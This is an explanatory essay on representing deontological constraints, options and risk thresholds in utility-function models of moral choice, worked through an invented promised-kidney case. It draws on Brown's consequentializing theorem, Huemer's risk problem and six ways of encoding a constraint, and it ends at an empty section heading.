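# Modelling deontological values and moral constraints alongside utility functions

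## What does a utility model of moral choice leave out?

A utility function assigns a number to each alternative or outcome, and whoever uses it chooses the option with the highest number. Economists and computer scientists build most of their formal accounts of choice on such functions, and researchers now also use them to model moral judgments, such as who should get a donated kidney or whom a self-driving car should spare. Deontology is a family of moral theories on which good results are not all that matters. Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best result, and that people may often do less than the best without doing wrong. A rule that picks the highest score seems to have no place for an act that is forbidden however high its score. How serious this conflict is depends on which deontological claim one wants to model and how much one is willing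 to change the formal model.

### Cases, features and weights

The usual set-up comes from preference elicitation, the attempt to learn what people value from their answers to questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard version. A case is a list of numbers, one for each feature, and a utility function u turns the list into a score. A person prefers case x to case y exactly when u(x) > u(y). The researcher can't observe u directly, so she collects answers to pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads descriptions of two cases and says which should be preferred. She then looks for a function that would have produced the same answers.

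Keswani and colleagues reproduce one such question from a study of kidney allocation. There is one kidney. Patient A works 10 hours a week, would gain 25 years of life, has 3 elderly dependents and has waited 5 years. Patient B works 30 hours a week, would gain the same 25 years, has no elderly dependents and has waited 1 year. To predict an answer one needs some form for u, and the common choice is linear:

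u(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Each weight w is the amount that one more unit of a feature adds to or subtracts from the score. The life-years cancel, so A scores higher when three times the weight on dependents plus four times the weight on waiting exceeds twenty times the weight on work. If someone's weights are 4 for a dependent, 1 for a year of waiting and 0.5 for an hour of work, the comparison is 16 to 10 and A gets the kidney. If the weight on work doubles, the comparison is 16 to 20 and B gets it.

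Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change any answer, so the weights have meaning only relative to each other. For the person just described, one dependent counts as much as four years on the waiting list or eight hours of weekly work. In a linear model, every weighted feature trades off against every other at a fixed rate, which causes most of the difficulty in modelling deontological values.

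Linear utility is still the default. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, call it the canonical representation for preferences over several attributes, and they prove a result that helps explain why it is so widely used. If we assume only that more of a good thing never lowers the score, finding the best outcome for just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Some extra structure is needed, and linearity is the simplest kind. This argument for linearity rests on tractability and gives no reason to think that anyone's morality is linear.

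So far the person choosing knows what each choice will bring. When she does not, the standard tool is expected utility, the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, writes it in the familiar way:

EU(a) = Σ Pr(o | a) · u(o), summed over the possible outcomes o of act a

In *Duty and Doubt*, Seth Lazar describes a firefighter deciding whether to burn off dry vegetation before the fire season. She multiplies the utility of a clean burn by the probability that the weather holds, multiplies the utility of a catastrophic fire by the probability that the weather turns, and adds the two. She does the same for leaving the vegetation alone and compares the totals.

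Keswani and colleagues use u to describe how a person judges, whether or not she judges well. For Smith, utilities measure objective value, probabilities are those the agent's evidence supports, and the agent may permissibly choose any act with the highest expected utility. A function could predict nearly all of someone's verdicts and still be useless as a moral theory, and a correct moral theory might not describe anyone's actual judgments, so an objection to one project does not automatically apply to the other.

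### Utility without utilitarianism

A utility function, in the sense used here, represents only how options are ranked, and the ranking can be based on any reasons. The word "utility" misleads people because it suggests utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure or welfare. Using a utility function doesn't assume that view.

Some people would rank a patient lower for a transplant because of a crime committed years ago, even though the transplant would help that patient as much as anyone else. A utility model can give "has a criminal record" a negative weight, but it handles that feature like any other and so leaves out the fact that these people are not comparing future benefits. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of kidney-allocation decisions, cites earlier research which found that the general public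 treats criminal record and number of dependents as morally relevant.

Philosophers reach the same conclusion in a different way. Lazar takes utility to be a measure of "normative support", meaning how strongly the reasons favour an outcome, whatever those reasons are. In Piers Rawling's *Deontology*, even a consequentialist, who thinks that we should always bring about the best state of affairs, may count a broken promise as bad in itself, because a state of affairs can include past events and so contain both the promise and its breach. Smith likewise includes in an outcome the act that led to it. "The kidney goes to A" and "the kidney goes to A in breach of a promise to B" are then different outcomes and can have different utilities.

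One might worry that if every morally relevant fact can go into the description of the outcome, saying that someone has a utility function tells us very little about her. Smith leaves open whether a framework that reproduces a deontologist's verdicts also accurately represents her reasons for them.

A more practical limit is that a utility function can weigh only the features someone has listed. Zilberstein and colleagues want to ask people about the long-run results of a whole allocation system, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant and equity, rather than which of two patients should get an organ. They argue that questions about individual patients confuse the means with the ends. This makes good sense for designing a policy, but those results don't include a promise made to a particular patient, and a deontologist may well object to a policy because of its means.

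### What deontologists want to add

A constraint is a prohibition on a kind of act that holds even when breaking it would bring about more good. Rawling's example is an angry mob that will kill many innocent people unless you kill one innocent person. An absolute constraint against killing the innocent holds no matter how much good is at stake, while a threshold constraint can be overridden if the good at stake is large enough, perhaps when thousands would otherwise die.

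A constraint against killing is a requirement not to kill, which is different from a very strong dislike of killings. Someone who merely thinks killings are terrible will want as few of them as possible, and so will kill one person if that is the only way to stop five other people from each committing a murder. A deontologist who accepts the constraint will refuse, even though more killings will happen as a result.

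Keeping an absolute constraint may mean letting a city die. Threshold constraints avoid that, but it is hard to justify where the threshold should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* asks why the threshold for torturing an innocent person should be a thousand lives saved rather than nine hundred or two thousand. On one version, the threshold varies with the seriousness of the wrong, so it takes far less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Anyone who writes a threshold into a formal model has to pick a number or a formula for it, and deontologists have not yet agreed on a principled way to do so.

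Most deontologists also distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Someone who holds a baby's head under water until it drowns kills it, while someone who walks past a baby lying face down in a puddle fails to save it. The second act is also appalling, but on this view it breaches a different and usually weaker duty. A model that counts only deaths and survivals cannot represent this distinction. Suppose one surgeon cuts up a healthy patient to save five others, and another, who can treat either one patient or five, treats the five. In both cases one person dies and five live, so the model gives the two acts the same score.

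Deontologists disagree about which feature would separate them. Some look to whether the agent caused the death, others to whether she intended it, and others to whether she used the victim's body as a means. Each answer adds a different entry to the list and leads to different verdicts in hard cases. Many critics think that none of these differences matters morally. If they are right, leaving the differences out is not a flaw in the model. This is a dispute in moral philosophy that no choice of formalism will settle.

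Some duties are also relative to the agent. Parents have obligations to their own children that strangers do not share, and a person who makes a promise owes the recipient something that nobody else owes. In Lazar's example, you may not neglect your own children even if, by doing so, you could ensure that more children were lovingly cared for by their own parents. A single ranking of outcomes shared by everyone cannot represent whose children they are. The obvious fix is to give each agent her own ranking, with her own breaches marked as hers. There is a separate literature on whether a utility function amended in this way really captures a constraint.

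A utility model also has trouble representing options, which are moral permissions to choose something other than the best available act. Suppose you hold the last ticket to a play, and a friend would enjoy it somewhat more than you would. Giving the ticket away would be better, but keeping it would also be all right. If giving scores higher, the model makes keeping wrong. If you add weight to your own pleasure until keeping scores higher, the model makes giving wrong, which is absurd. A tie would permit both, but it would also deny that giving is better, leaving no room for supererogation, which means doing more than duty requires. The worry about constraints was whether the scores were right, but options can be a problem even when the scores are right, because the model requires choosing the act with the highest score.

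### The promised kidney

We will try every proposal on the following invented case, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

A hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Patient A would gain 20 years of life from the transplant and patient B would gain 5. In the certain version, the hospital has promised the kidney to B. In the risky version, the hospital's records are incomplete, and there is a 0.02 probability that it promised the kidney to B.

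If only life-years count, A wins by 20 to 5 in both versions. So add a feature for breaking a promise, with a penalty of k life-years. In the certain version, giving the kidney to A scores 20 − k and giving it to B scores 5, so B comes out ahead when k is more than 15. In the risky version the expected utility of giving it to A is

0.98 × 20 + 0.02 × (20 − k) = 20 − 0.02k

and B comes out ahead only when k is more than 750. With a penalty of 100, for instance, the hospital should keep a promise that it certainly made (5 against −80) and should disregard one that it probably did not make (18 against 5).

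Many people would accept both answers. A 2% chance of a forgotten promise seems a poor reason to deny A twenty years of life so that B can have five. But a large enough benefit can still outweigh the penalty. At k = 100, even a promise that was certainly made should be broken under the model if A would gain more than 105 years. No single patient could gain that much, so with one kidney the penalty has the same effect as an absolute constraint. The two differ only when breaking the promise would benefit many patients.

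Promise-keeping is a mild example, and a constraint against killing would be more typical. Few deontologists would call the duty to keep promises absolute, and Rawling thinks that you should break a fairly trivial promise for a great career opportunity. But the hospital's promise makes the exchange rate easy to see, because it sets life-years against a breach. The duty is also plainly relative to the agent, since this hospital would not be breaking its word if another hospital had made the promise. The case raises the question of harm too, because it is unclear whether turning B away harms B or merely fails to help. The answer may depend on whether the promise had already given B a claim to the kidney. The case does not involve options, because the hospital gives up nothing of its own either way, so the theatre ticket is a better example of those.

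### Which part of the framework to change

Smith divides a decision framework into a set of acts, a set of possible outcomes, a risk function that measures the risk of each outcome under each act, a value function that measures how good or bad each outcome is, and a decision rule that selects acts using these two functions. Expected utility theory uses probabilities for the risk function, utilities for the value function, and maximising expected utility as the decision rule. Someone who dislikes the results can change any of these three.

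Changing the risk function means treating the 0.02 probability of violation differently. One might ignore risks that are small enough or, as Smith proposes, measure risk by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how probable it is. A related idea is to forbid any act whose probability of violation is above a set risk threshold. The hospital may then give the kidney to A if the threshold is 0.05, but not if it is 0.01. This differs from the threshold in a threshold constraint, which is an amount of good.

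Changing the value function could mean making k very large or infinite, or putting it on a separate scale that takes lexical priority, so that no quantity of life-years outweighs it. It could also mean counting harm done to B in addition to how B ends up.

In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) proposes a decision rule called Filtered Maximization, which gives outcomes a "duty value" and uses it to filter out acts. Lazar still ranks acts by expected utility but lets people choose a lower-ranked one when the better acts would require too much sacrifice from them.

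The choice between these is partly about where to record the adjustment. Expected utility multiplies a probability by a utility, and Lazar points out that any product reached by adjusting the probability can also be reached by adjusting the utility. The verdict in the risky version therefore does not by itself show which one to adjust. Lazar advises changing the treatment of probability only for reasons to do with evidence, and putting moral reasons into the utilities. He offers no similar solution for options, because as long as the rule is to maximise, no adjustment to either number can make it permissible to keep the ticket and still better to give it away.

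## Can a utility function represent a moral constraint?

When the person choosing knows exactly what each act will bring about, there are no probabilities to adjust, so a constraint has to go into either the values of the outcomes or the rule for choosing among them. Some philosophers think it can always go into the values. In a method they call consequentializing, they start from a non-consequentialist theory and look for a ranking of outcomes such that choosing the highest-ranked outcome always gives the theory's verdicts. The method works for most constraints, though it needs a peculiar ranking, and it fails when conflicting constraints make every act wrong.

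### Putting the act into the outcome

In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) takes the recipe from the philosopher James Dreier. It is to find the features of an act that are relevant under a theory and build them into the act's consequences. The penalty of k life-years for breaking the hospital's promise was a simple example.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a mechanical way to represent a moral constraint with a utility function. One ranks the outcome of every act a moral theory permits above the outcome of every available act it forbids. If the theory also treats some acts as morally better than others, the ranking includes that order too. The resulting numbers needn't measure how good anything is. According to the encyclopedia's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, they can also depend on who is choosing.

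They have to depend on it in the case of the five murderers whom you can stop only by killing one innocent person. Let every killing subtract w from an outcome's score. Refusing then scores −5w and killing scores −w, so killing comes out ahead. Making killings worse doesn't help, because a larger w multiplies both scores, and killing still wins whether w is 1 or 1,000. The function needs a separate, heavier weight K for the agent's own killings:

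u_i(o) = −K × (killings by agent i in o) − (killings by others in o)

Now refusing scores −5 and killing scores −K, so you should refuse whenever K is greater than 5. Each murderer has a function of the same form, but his gives the heavy weight to his own killings, so the six of you rank the same outcomes differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a milder example, in which Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. A bystander should think two broken promises worse than one, but Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he may rank the outcomes the other way round.

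The agent-relative function still favours killing in some cases where many deontologists would forbid it. Suppose that last night you planted a bomb that will kill five people, and the only way to stop it now is to kill a sixth person who had nothing to do with it. If you do nothing, you will have killed five people, which the function values at −5K. Killing the sixth person gives −K, so the function favours killing again. It would also favour killing one person now to prevent yourself from killing five tomorrow. On one traditional view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology, we may not intentionally kill an innocent person even to reduce the number of such killings that we ourselves will commit.

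So the heavy weight has to apply only to what the agent does now, at time t:

u_{i,t}(o) = −K × (killings that i commits by acting at t) − (all other killings in o)

Doing nothing scores −5 again and killing scores −K. The deaths from the bomb still count against doing nothing, but only at the rate for other people's killings. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Schroeder (2017) describes the general method, which makes value relative to an agent and a time and turns an absolute constraint against lying into, roughly, the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Because the heavy weight shifts to each new act, the same person can rank the same two outcomes differently on Monday and Tuesday, which matters for any agent that plans several acts in advance.

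### Verdicts that fit no ranking

If this could be done for every moral theory, then saying that someone's morality fits a ranking would tell us nothing about it. Brown shows that it can't. He represents a theory by a rightness function, which takes an agent i and a finite set A of available outcomes and returns R_i(A), the outcomes that i may permissibly bring about. A theory counts as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of all possible outcomes such that R_i(A) always contains all and only the top-ranked members of A. ("Complete" means that any two outcomes are comparable, and "transitive" means that if z is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as x, then z is at least as good as x.) Brown proves that a theory meets this definition exactly when it satisfies three conditions:

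- Agent neutrality: R_i(A) = R_j(A), so any two agents who face the same outcomes may choose the same ones.
- No moral dilemmas: R_i(A) is never empty.
- Dominance: if x is permissible and y is not in some situation where both are available, then y is never permissible when x is available.

The proof ranks y at least as good as x when y is permissible in a choice between just those two. Something is always permissible, so any two outcomes are comparable. Now suppose the ranking is not transitive. Then there are outcomes x, y and z such that z is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as x, but z is not permissible in a choice between z and x. So x must be permissible in that choice, and by dominance z is not permissible in a choice among all three. If y were permissible among the three, dominance would rule out z in the choice between y and z, where we assumed z is permissible.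 So y is not permissible among the three either, and the same reasoning rules out x. Then none of the three is permissible, which contradicts the condition that there are no dilemmas.

Constraints violate agent neutrality. If Ann and Ben each had to choose between an outcome in which only Ann violates someone's rights and one in which only Ben does, Ann should choose the second and Ben the first. One reply is to rank pairs of an outcome and an agent, as u_i does. Brown answers that there would then be many rankings and not exactly one, because how Ann's pairs compare with Ben's makes no difference to what either should do. There would no longer be a single thing, the good, that everyone ought to maximise.

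He is right about that, but this is a reason not to call the theory consequentialist, and someone can model the theory without calling it that. Brown's proof uses agent neutrality only in the last step, to extend one agent's ranking to everyone else. Without it, the other two conditions still give each agent at each time her own complete and transitive ranking, and any such ranking of finitely many outcomes can be represented with numbers.

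Dominance is harder to get around. Brown's example is a satisficing theory that permits any outcome with at least 80% of the well-being in the best one available. If the outcomes are worth 100, 80 and 120, the theory permits the one worth 100 but not the one worth 80. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the theory permits both. No fixed scores can produce both verdicts, because the outcome worth 80 would have to score lower than the outcome worth 100 in the first choice and the same in the second.

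Some prohibitions behave like this too. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. It is greedy to take the biggest piece of cake at a dinner party. When there is a big, a medium and a small piece, a polite guest may take the medium one. Once the big piece has gone, she may not, because the medium piece is now the biggest.

We could treat "the medium piece when a bigger one is available" and "the medium piece when it is the biggest" as two different alternatives. But Dietrich and List point out that if we describe alternatives so fully that each can occur in only one situation, any set of verdicts will fit some ranking. In the kidney case, likewise, a modeller can reasonably include a broken promise in the description of an outcome. But if the modeller also includes the full list of patients waiting that day, the utility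 function will fit every past decision without helping to predict new ones.

Permissions to do less than the best also violate dominance. Brown discusses a theory on which an act is permissible if it is best for everyone or best for everyone except the agent. Suppose the agent can bring about (1, 1), (0, 1) or (1, 0), where the first number is her own well-being and the second is someone else's. She may choose (1, 1) or (0, 1), but not (1, 0). If (1, 1) is no longer available, (1, 0) becomes permissible alongside (0, 1). Consequentializers usually handle such permissions with two rankings, forbidding an act only when some alternative ranks higher on both. This gives the right verdicts in such cases but requires two utility functions.

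### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A function could reproduce all of a theory's verdicts and still misrepresent the theory. In *Modelling the Moral Dimension of Decisions*, Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) argue that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories, but that other versions fit less easily. They conclude that decision theory is not exclusively consequentialist, but not necessarily ethically neutral either. They add that a model may give the right answers about what to do without settling whether it captures the theory's motivation. Lazar objects that their account leaves out supererogation and options, and gives deontologists no argument for adopting expected utility.

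The worry about motivation is old. The philosophers E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross thought that broken promises are bad, if they are bad at all, only because it is wrong to break them. A theory that ranks broken promises low and then derives their wrongness from that ranking reverses this explanation. More recently, Christopher Howard has made a similar objection using a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He thinks you should refuse because of the value of the person you would be killing. On the consequentialized theory, you should refuse because you ought to prefer the outcome in which you yourself have not killed anyone, and Howard finds this self-indulgent.

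The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the victim's value can explain the preference. On this account, you ought to prefer not to use her as a mere means because she is owed respect, and killing her is wrong because you ought to have that preference. This seems to answer Howard, since a reason can come from the victim and still depend on what you ought to prefer.

The bomb case is harder for the consequentializer. If the agent-relative ranking rests on your special responsibility for your own acts, then you are also responsible for last night's bomb, which seems to favour killing the sixth person. The entry leaves open whether a consequentializer can explain why it is sometimes wrong to violate a constraint even to minimise your own violations. Giving the heavy weight only to present acts yields the right verdict, but your responsibility for your own acts does not explain why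 past acts should weigh less.

Whether this matters depends on what the model is for. Lazar consequentializes only to apply decision theory to a deontological view, and for that purpose correct verdicts are enough. But people's reasons also determine what they would do if their beliefs changed. Two people might agree that an act is right exactly when it maximises happiness, one because she thinks happiness is what matters and the other because she thinks God wills that we maximise it. If both came to believe that God willed cruelty, only the second would have to change her verdicts.

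Dietrich and List propose including reasons in the model. They represent a theory by specifying which properties of the alternatives matter in each context, and which sets of properties outweigh which others. These properties need not be intrinsic to the alternatives. Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing their framework, points out that people care whether taking a biscuit would be polite, which isn't an intrinsic property of the biscuit. The rule about cake then needs only one property, being the biggest piece available, and the alternatives stay the same across situations. In one model of the kidney case, breaking a promise might outweigh any number of life-years, while in another, disappointing B might. The two models could give the same verdict in every tested case but different verdicts about a promise that B had forgotten.

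### Six ways to write down a constraint

If we only want a utility function to match a constraint's verdicts, there are several ways to do it. For each act a, let V(a) be the good it does apart from any breach, measured here in life-years. Let n(a) be the number of breaches the agent would commit by doing a now. Since n counts only this agent's breaches in this act, it is already relative to agent and time.

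**A filter** removes the forbidden acts before comparing the rest:

P = {a : n(a) = 0}; choose the act in P with the highest V(a)

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) proposes a filter of this kind for AI systems. An act must respect other people's autonomy, and the agent must still be able to act on her reasons if everyone with the same reasons did likewise. Stealing a watch because you want it and can get away with it fails the second test, because if everyone did it, shops would install better security and you could no longer get away with it. Among the available acts that pass both tests, the agent must choose one that produces the most utility, so the theft is excluded from the comparison however much good it would do.

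**A finite penalty** subtracts a fixed amount for each breach:

U(a) = V(a) − k · n(a)

**A threshold constraint** gives way at a stated amount of good, T. Let V₀ be the highest V(a) among the acts that involve no breach. Then

U(a) = V(a) − p(a), where p(a) = 0 if n(a) = 0 or V(a) − V₀ ≥ T, and p(a) = ∞ otherwise

Below T this is an absolute ban, and at T the ban disappears. Under certainty, it gives the same verdicts as a finite penalty with k = T, except in a tie, provided that no act involves more than one breach and at least one involves none. The two can differ when an act involves several breaches. Suppose that breaking two promises would gain 150 more life-years than keeping both. A penalty of 100 per promise comes to 200 and rules this out, while a threshold of 100 allows it. Threshold deontologists often present their view as quite different from weighing promises against benefits.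 In simple cases under certainty, the difference would have to lie in their reasons, because the verdicts are the same.

**An infinite disutility** makes the penalty larger than any benefit:

U(a) = V(a) − ∞ · n(a), counting the last term as zero when n(a) = 0

Smith explains why people resort to infinite disutility. If one death must be worse than any number of headaches, and each headache adds the same disutility, then the death's disutility has to be infinite, because the total from enough headaches would exceed any finite amount.

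**A lexically ordered vector** avoids infinity by keeping two scores:

U(a) = ⟨−n(a), V(a)⟩

We compare two vectors by their first numbers and look at the second numbers only if the first are tied, as in alphabetical order. Smith gives a death ⟨−1, 0⟩ and a headache ⟨0, −1⟩, so ten million headaches come to ⟨0, −10,000,000⟩ and still rank above the death. He takes this to mean that headaches carry no moral weight in the comparison while a life is at stake, not that a death is infinitely worse than a headache. The vector can also have more places, for instance killings first, broken promises second and life-years third.

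**A penalty above a bound** uses one ordinary number. If V(a) is always between 0 and some maximum M, choose K greater than M:

U(a) = V(a) − K · n(a)

An act with fewer breaches then always ranks higher, because each extra breach subtracts K and everything else together can make up at most M. Under certainty, this gives exactly the same verdicts as the lexical vector. It avoids the argument for infinity by assuming that benefits cannot add up without limit. If life-years have no natural maximum, we can replace V with V/(V + 100), which keeps rising but never reaches 1, and set K = 1. Twenty life-years become about 0.17 and a thousand become about 0.91. This compression changes no verdicts under certainty, where only the order of the scores matters, but it can change them under risk, where the sizes of the differences also matter.

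The table applies all six to three versions of the promised-kidney case. The first is the certain version from before. In the second, giving the kidney to A would start a chain of donations among patients' relatives, and the patients would gain 1,000 years between them. In the third, there is no chain, but the hospital has carelessly promised the same kidney to both A and B. It could also leave the kidney unused, which would break both promises and help nobody. The finite penalty and the threshold are both 100 life-years, M is 10,000 and K is 10,001.

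| Encoding | Promised to B; A would gain 20 years | Promised to B; giving it to A brings 1,000 years | Promised to both; A would gain 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | B | B | No permissible act |
| Finite penalty | B (5 against −80) | A (900 against 5) | A (−80 against −95 for B and −200 for unused) |
| Threshold constraint | B (A's extra 15 years are below 100) | A (the extra 995 years are above 100) | No verdict, because V₀ is undefined |
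| Infinite disutility | B (5 against −∞) | B (5 against −∞) | All three acts permissible (−∞ each) |
| Lexical vector | B (⟨0, 5⟩ against ⟨−1, 20⟩) | B (⟨0, 5⟩ against ⟨−1, 1,000⟩) | A (⟨−1, 20⟩ against ⟨−1, 5⟩ and ⟨−2, 0⟩) |
| Penalty above a bound | B (5 against −9,981) | B (5 against −9,001) | A (−9,981 against −9,996 for B and −20,002 for unused) |

B gets the kidney under all six encodings in the first version, so a researcher who asked people only about cases like that one couldn't tell which encoding described them. The chain of donations separates the encodings that let a large benefit override a promise from those that don't.

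Infinite disutility has its strangest result in the double promise case, where it makes throwing the kidney away permissible. All three acts are infinitely bad, so they tie for the highest score at minus infinity. As Smith notes, following the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach, a rule that permits whichever acts score highest therefore permits all three instead of forbidding them.

### When every act is forbidden

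A filter rules out every act when no available act satisfies all the constraints. For example, the hospital can keep its promise to A or its promise to B, but not both. Brown makes the same point about rights. If violating a right is always wrong, and there are enough rights that people sometimes can't avoid violating one, then sometimes every act is wrong. Under certainty, the filter and the lexical utility vector make the same choice whenever at least one act passes the filter, and they differ only when none does.

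Prohibitions on actions can't conflict in this way if the agent can refrain from all the prohibited actions at once. A hospital that must not kill and must not lie can always comply by doing nothing and keeping quiet. Conflicts can arise when a duty can be breached by doing nothing, as with a promise to deliver a kidney, or when the agent can't refrain, as with a driver who will hit somebody whichever way she steers.

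One response is to accept that the hospital is in a dilemma and that whatever it does will be wrong. Brown finds moral dilemmas implausible and considers it an advantage of consequentialism that it rules them out. People who do believe in them have tried to represent them with unusual rankings. Martin Peterson suggests a cycle, in which giving the kidney to A ranks above giving it to B, giving it to B ranks above leaving it unused, and leaving it unused ranks above giving it to A. Every act then ranks below some alternative, so every act is wrong. But no utility function can represent this ranking, because the number assigned to giving the kidney to A would have to be greater than itself. This cycle also makes little sense for the hospital, which has no reason to prefer wasting the kidney to giving it to A.

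Brown argues that an incomplete ranking does not help. If giving the kidney to A and giving it to B are not comparable, a rule that requires an act to be at least as good as every alternative would forbid both. But an act is one of the best available if no alternative is better, he says, and consequentialism can't forbid one of the best. He compares someone who promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral. If no sight is more impressive, that person has kept the promise, even if the cathedral and Stonehenge are not comparable.

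The hospital still has to do something with the kidney. It could state its constraints more carefully, so that they conflict less often. Kim and colleagues discuss someone who pulls a pedestrian out of the path of a car that the pedestrian hasn't noticed. The rescue doesn't violate the pedestrian's autonomy, because he had planned to cross only if no cars were coming. The hospital might similarly decide that a second promise of the same kidney was never binding. It would then again have a permissible act, although B might reasonably complain if his was the second promise and nobody had told him about the first.

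If careful wording doesn't remove the conflict, the hospital could rank its constraints and drop them, starting with the least important, until some act passes. Ranking doesn't help when the conflict is between two promises of the same kind. The hospital could then choose the act with the fewest breaches and, if several tie, the one that does the most good. With this fallback, the filter and the lexical vector give the same verdict in every case under certainty, and the kidney goes to A.

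Someone who believes in moral dilemmas will say that giving it to A is still wrong, though less wrong than the alternatives. The vector can't express that verdict, because its decision rule makes the top-ranked act permissible. But the −1 in ⟨−1, 20⟩ still shows that the hospital has broken its promise to B, and so may owe him an apology or compensation. A single total such as −80 doesn't show whether anyone broke a promise.

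## Can a constraint apply only when a violation is likely enough?

Each way of writing down a constraint under certainty starts by counting the breaches an act would involve. In the risky version of the kidney case, the hospital can't count them because it doesn't know whether it promised the kidney to B. The probability that it did is only 0.02. A filter that removes promise-breaking acts needs some rule for acts that might break a promise.

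Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three rules that an absolutist could adopt when an act has a probability p, on the agent's evidence, of being a violation:

- Forbid the act whenever p is above 0, however much good it would do.
- Forbid it regardless of the good only when p is exactly 1.
- Pick a risk threshold t between 0 and 1. Forbid the act regardless of the good when p is above t, and let good enough results justify it when p is below t.

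He argues that all three have unacceptable consequences.

### Any risk, or only certainty

If an absolute duty to keep promises rules out any risk of a violation, it forbids everything. Whatever you do today, there is a tiny probability that you once promised not to do it and have forgotten. Even giving the kidney to B would be forbidden, because the hospital might conceivably have promised it to A.

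Huemer's main example is criminal punishment. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. No trial establishes guilt with certainty, so a court that tolerated no risk of punishing the innocent could never punish anyone.

Some absolutists might try to make zero tolerance workable by narrowing the constraint to intended harm. On the doctrine of double effect, intending to harm an innocent person is much worse than foreseeing the harm as a side effect. A pilot who bombs a military target may not know whether civilians will die, but he might know for certain that he doesn't intend their deaths. Huemer doubts that people can be that certain of their own intentions. He also points out that someone may intend to harm a person without being sure whether that person is innocent. The absolutist then still has to say what probability of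 innocence is enough for the constraint to apply.

Applying the constraint only at p = 1 has the opposite problem. It would almost never apply, because almost nothing is completely certain. The hospital could have a signed copy of its promise to B and still be unable to rule out a forgery. Under this rule, it could then give the kidney to A if A stood to gain enough. Someone who thought the duty was absolute would probably not accept that.

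This leaves the risk threshold, which looks much more sensible, since courts convict people when the evidence is strong enough. But a system that convicts thousands of people on strong evidence will almost certainly punish some who are innocent. Huemer says that if it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, it also seems wrong to set up a system that one knows will do so.

### Two skiers and two kidneys

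The same problem arises with only two acts. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine a skier who is about to cause several deaths. You can stop him only by killing him, and you aren't sure whether he is endangering these people intentionally. Jackson and Smith assume that an absolutist would forbid killing him if he is doing so unintentionally. Huemer notes that many absolutists would disagree, so he prefers the example of criminal trials.

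In Two Skiers, a second skier threatens a different group of people. Suppose that the threshold t is 0.05 and that each skier independently has a 0.04 probability of being innocent. You may shoot either one, because 0.04 is below the threshold. But you may not shoot both, because the probability of killing at least one innocent person would then be 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which is above it. Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem.

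The hospital faces it as soon as a second kidney arrives. Suppose that patient C would gain much more from this kidney than patient D, and that there is a 0.02 probability that the hospital promised it to D. With a risk threshold of 0.03, the hospital may give the first kidney to A and may give the second to C. The probability that the two transfers together break at least one promise is

1 − 0.98² = 0.0396

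so it may not make both. This calculation assumes that the two possible promises are independent. If they were on the same missing page, so that the hospital made either both or neither, the combined probability would still be 0.02 and both transfers could go ahead.

Huemer thinks such verdicts violate a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong: if you may do X whether or not you do Y, and may do Y whether or not you do X, then you may do both. "Whether or not" excludes cases like a bomb that you can defuse by cutting either of two wires but that explodes if you cut both. Cutting one wire changes what cutting the other would do, but giving a kidney to A doesn't change what happens when the hospital gives another to C.

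An absolutist could reply that the second transfer becomes wrong once the hospital has made the first, because the threshold limits the total risk. This seems reasonable with only two kidneys. Huemer answers by considering policies that cover many acts. Suppose a court convicts only when the probability of innocence is below one thousandth of t. If t is 0.03, the limit is 3 in 100,000, an extremely strict standard. If every conviction carried nearly that much risk, the probability of having punished at least one innocent person would pass 0.03 after little more than a thousand convictions, and a large country would have to stop holding trials.

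It is also unclear whose risks should count towards the total. If each jury must count the risks taken by all other juries, the standard of proof rises with every trial in the country. If each jury counts only its own, one jury may convict at 95% certainty while another, which has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent, needs 99%. Neither seems a sensible way to set the standard of proof.

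Patrick Hawley proposes removing every alternative whose probability of a violation is above the threshold and then choosing among the rest. If "make both transfers" counts as an alternative, the hospital removes it and makes at most one of them. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, objects that this can remove every alternative. He imagines thirty patients who must each receive drug A or drug B. Each patient has a 0.9 probability of responding well to A, and whichever drug doesn't suit a patient will harm them. The doctor may not do anything that is more than 95% likely to harm someone, and may not give a patient the drug more likely to harm them. If everyone gets A, the probability that someone is harmed is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 0.96, so the first rule forbids it. The second rule forbids giving anyone B. The doctor therefore has no permitted alternative, even though giving everyone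 A is clearly the best thing to do.

A finite penalty avoids this problem. If each transfer is still worth making after we subtract 0.02k for the possible breach, then making both is also worthwhile, because the benefits and the penalties both add up. Huemer recommends treating moral constraints this way, but an absolutist can't accept that large enough benefits outweigh the penalty.

### A threshold for each person

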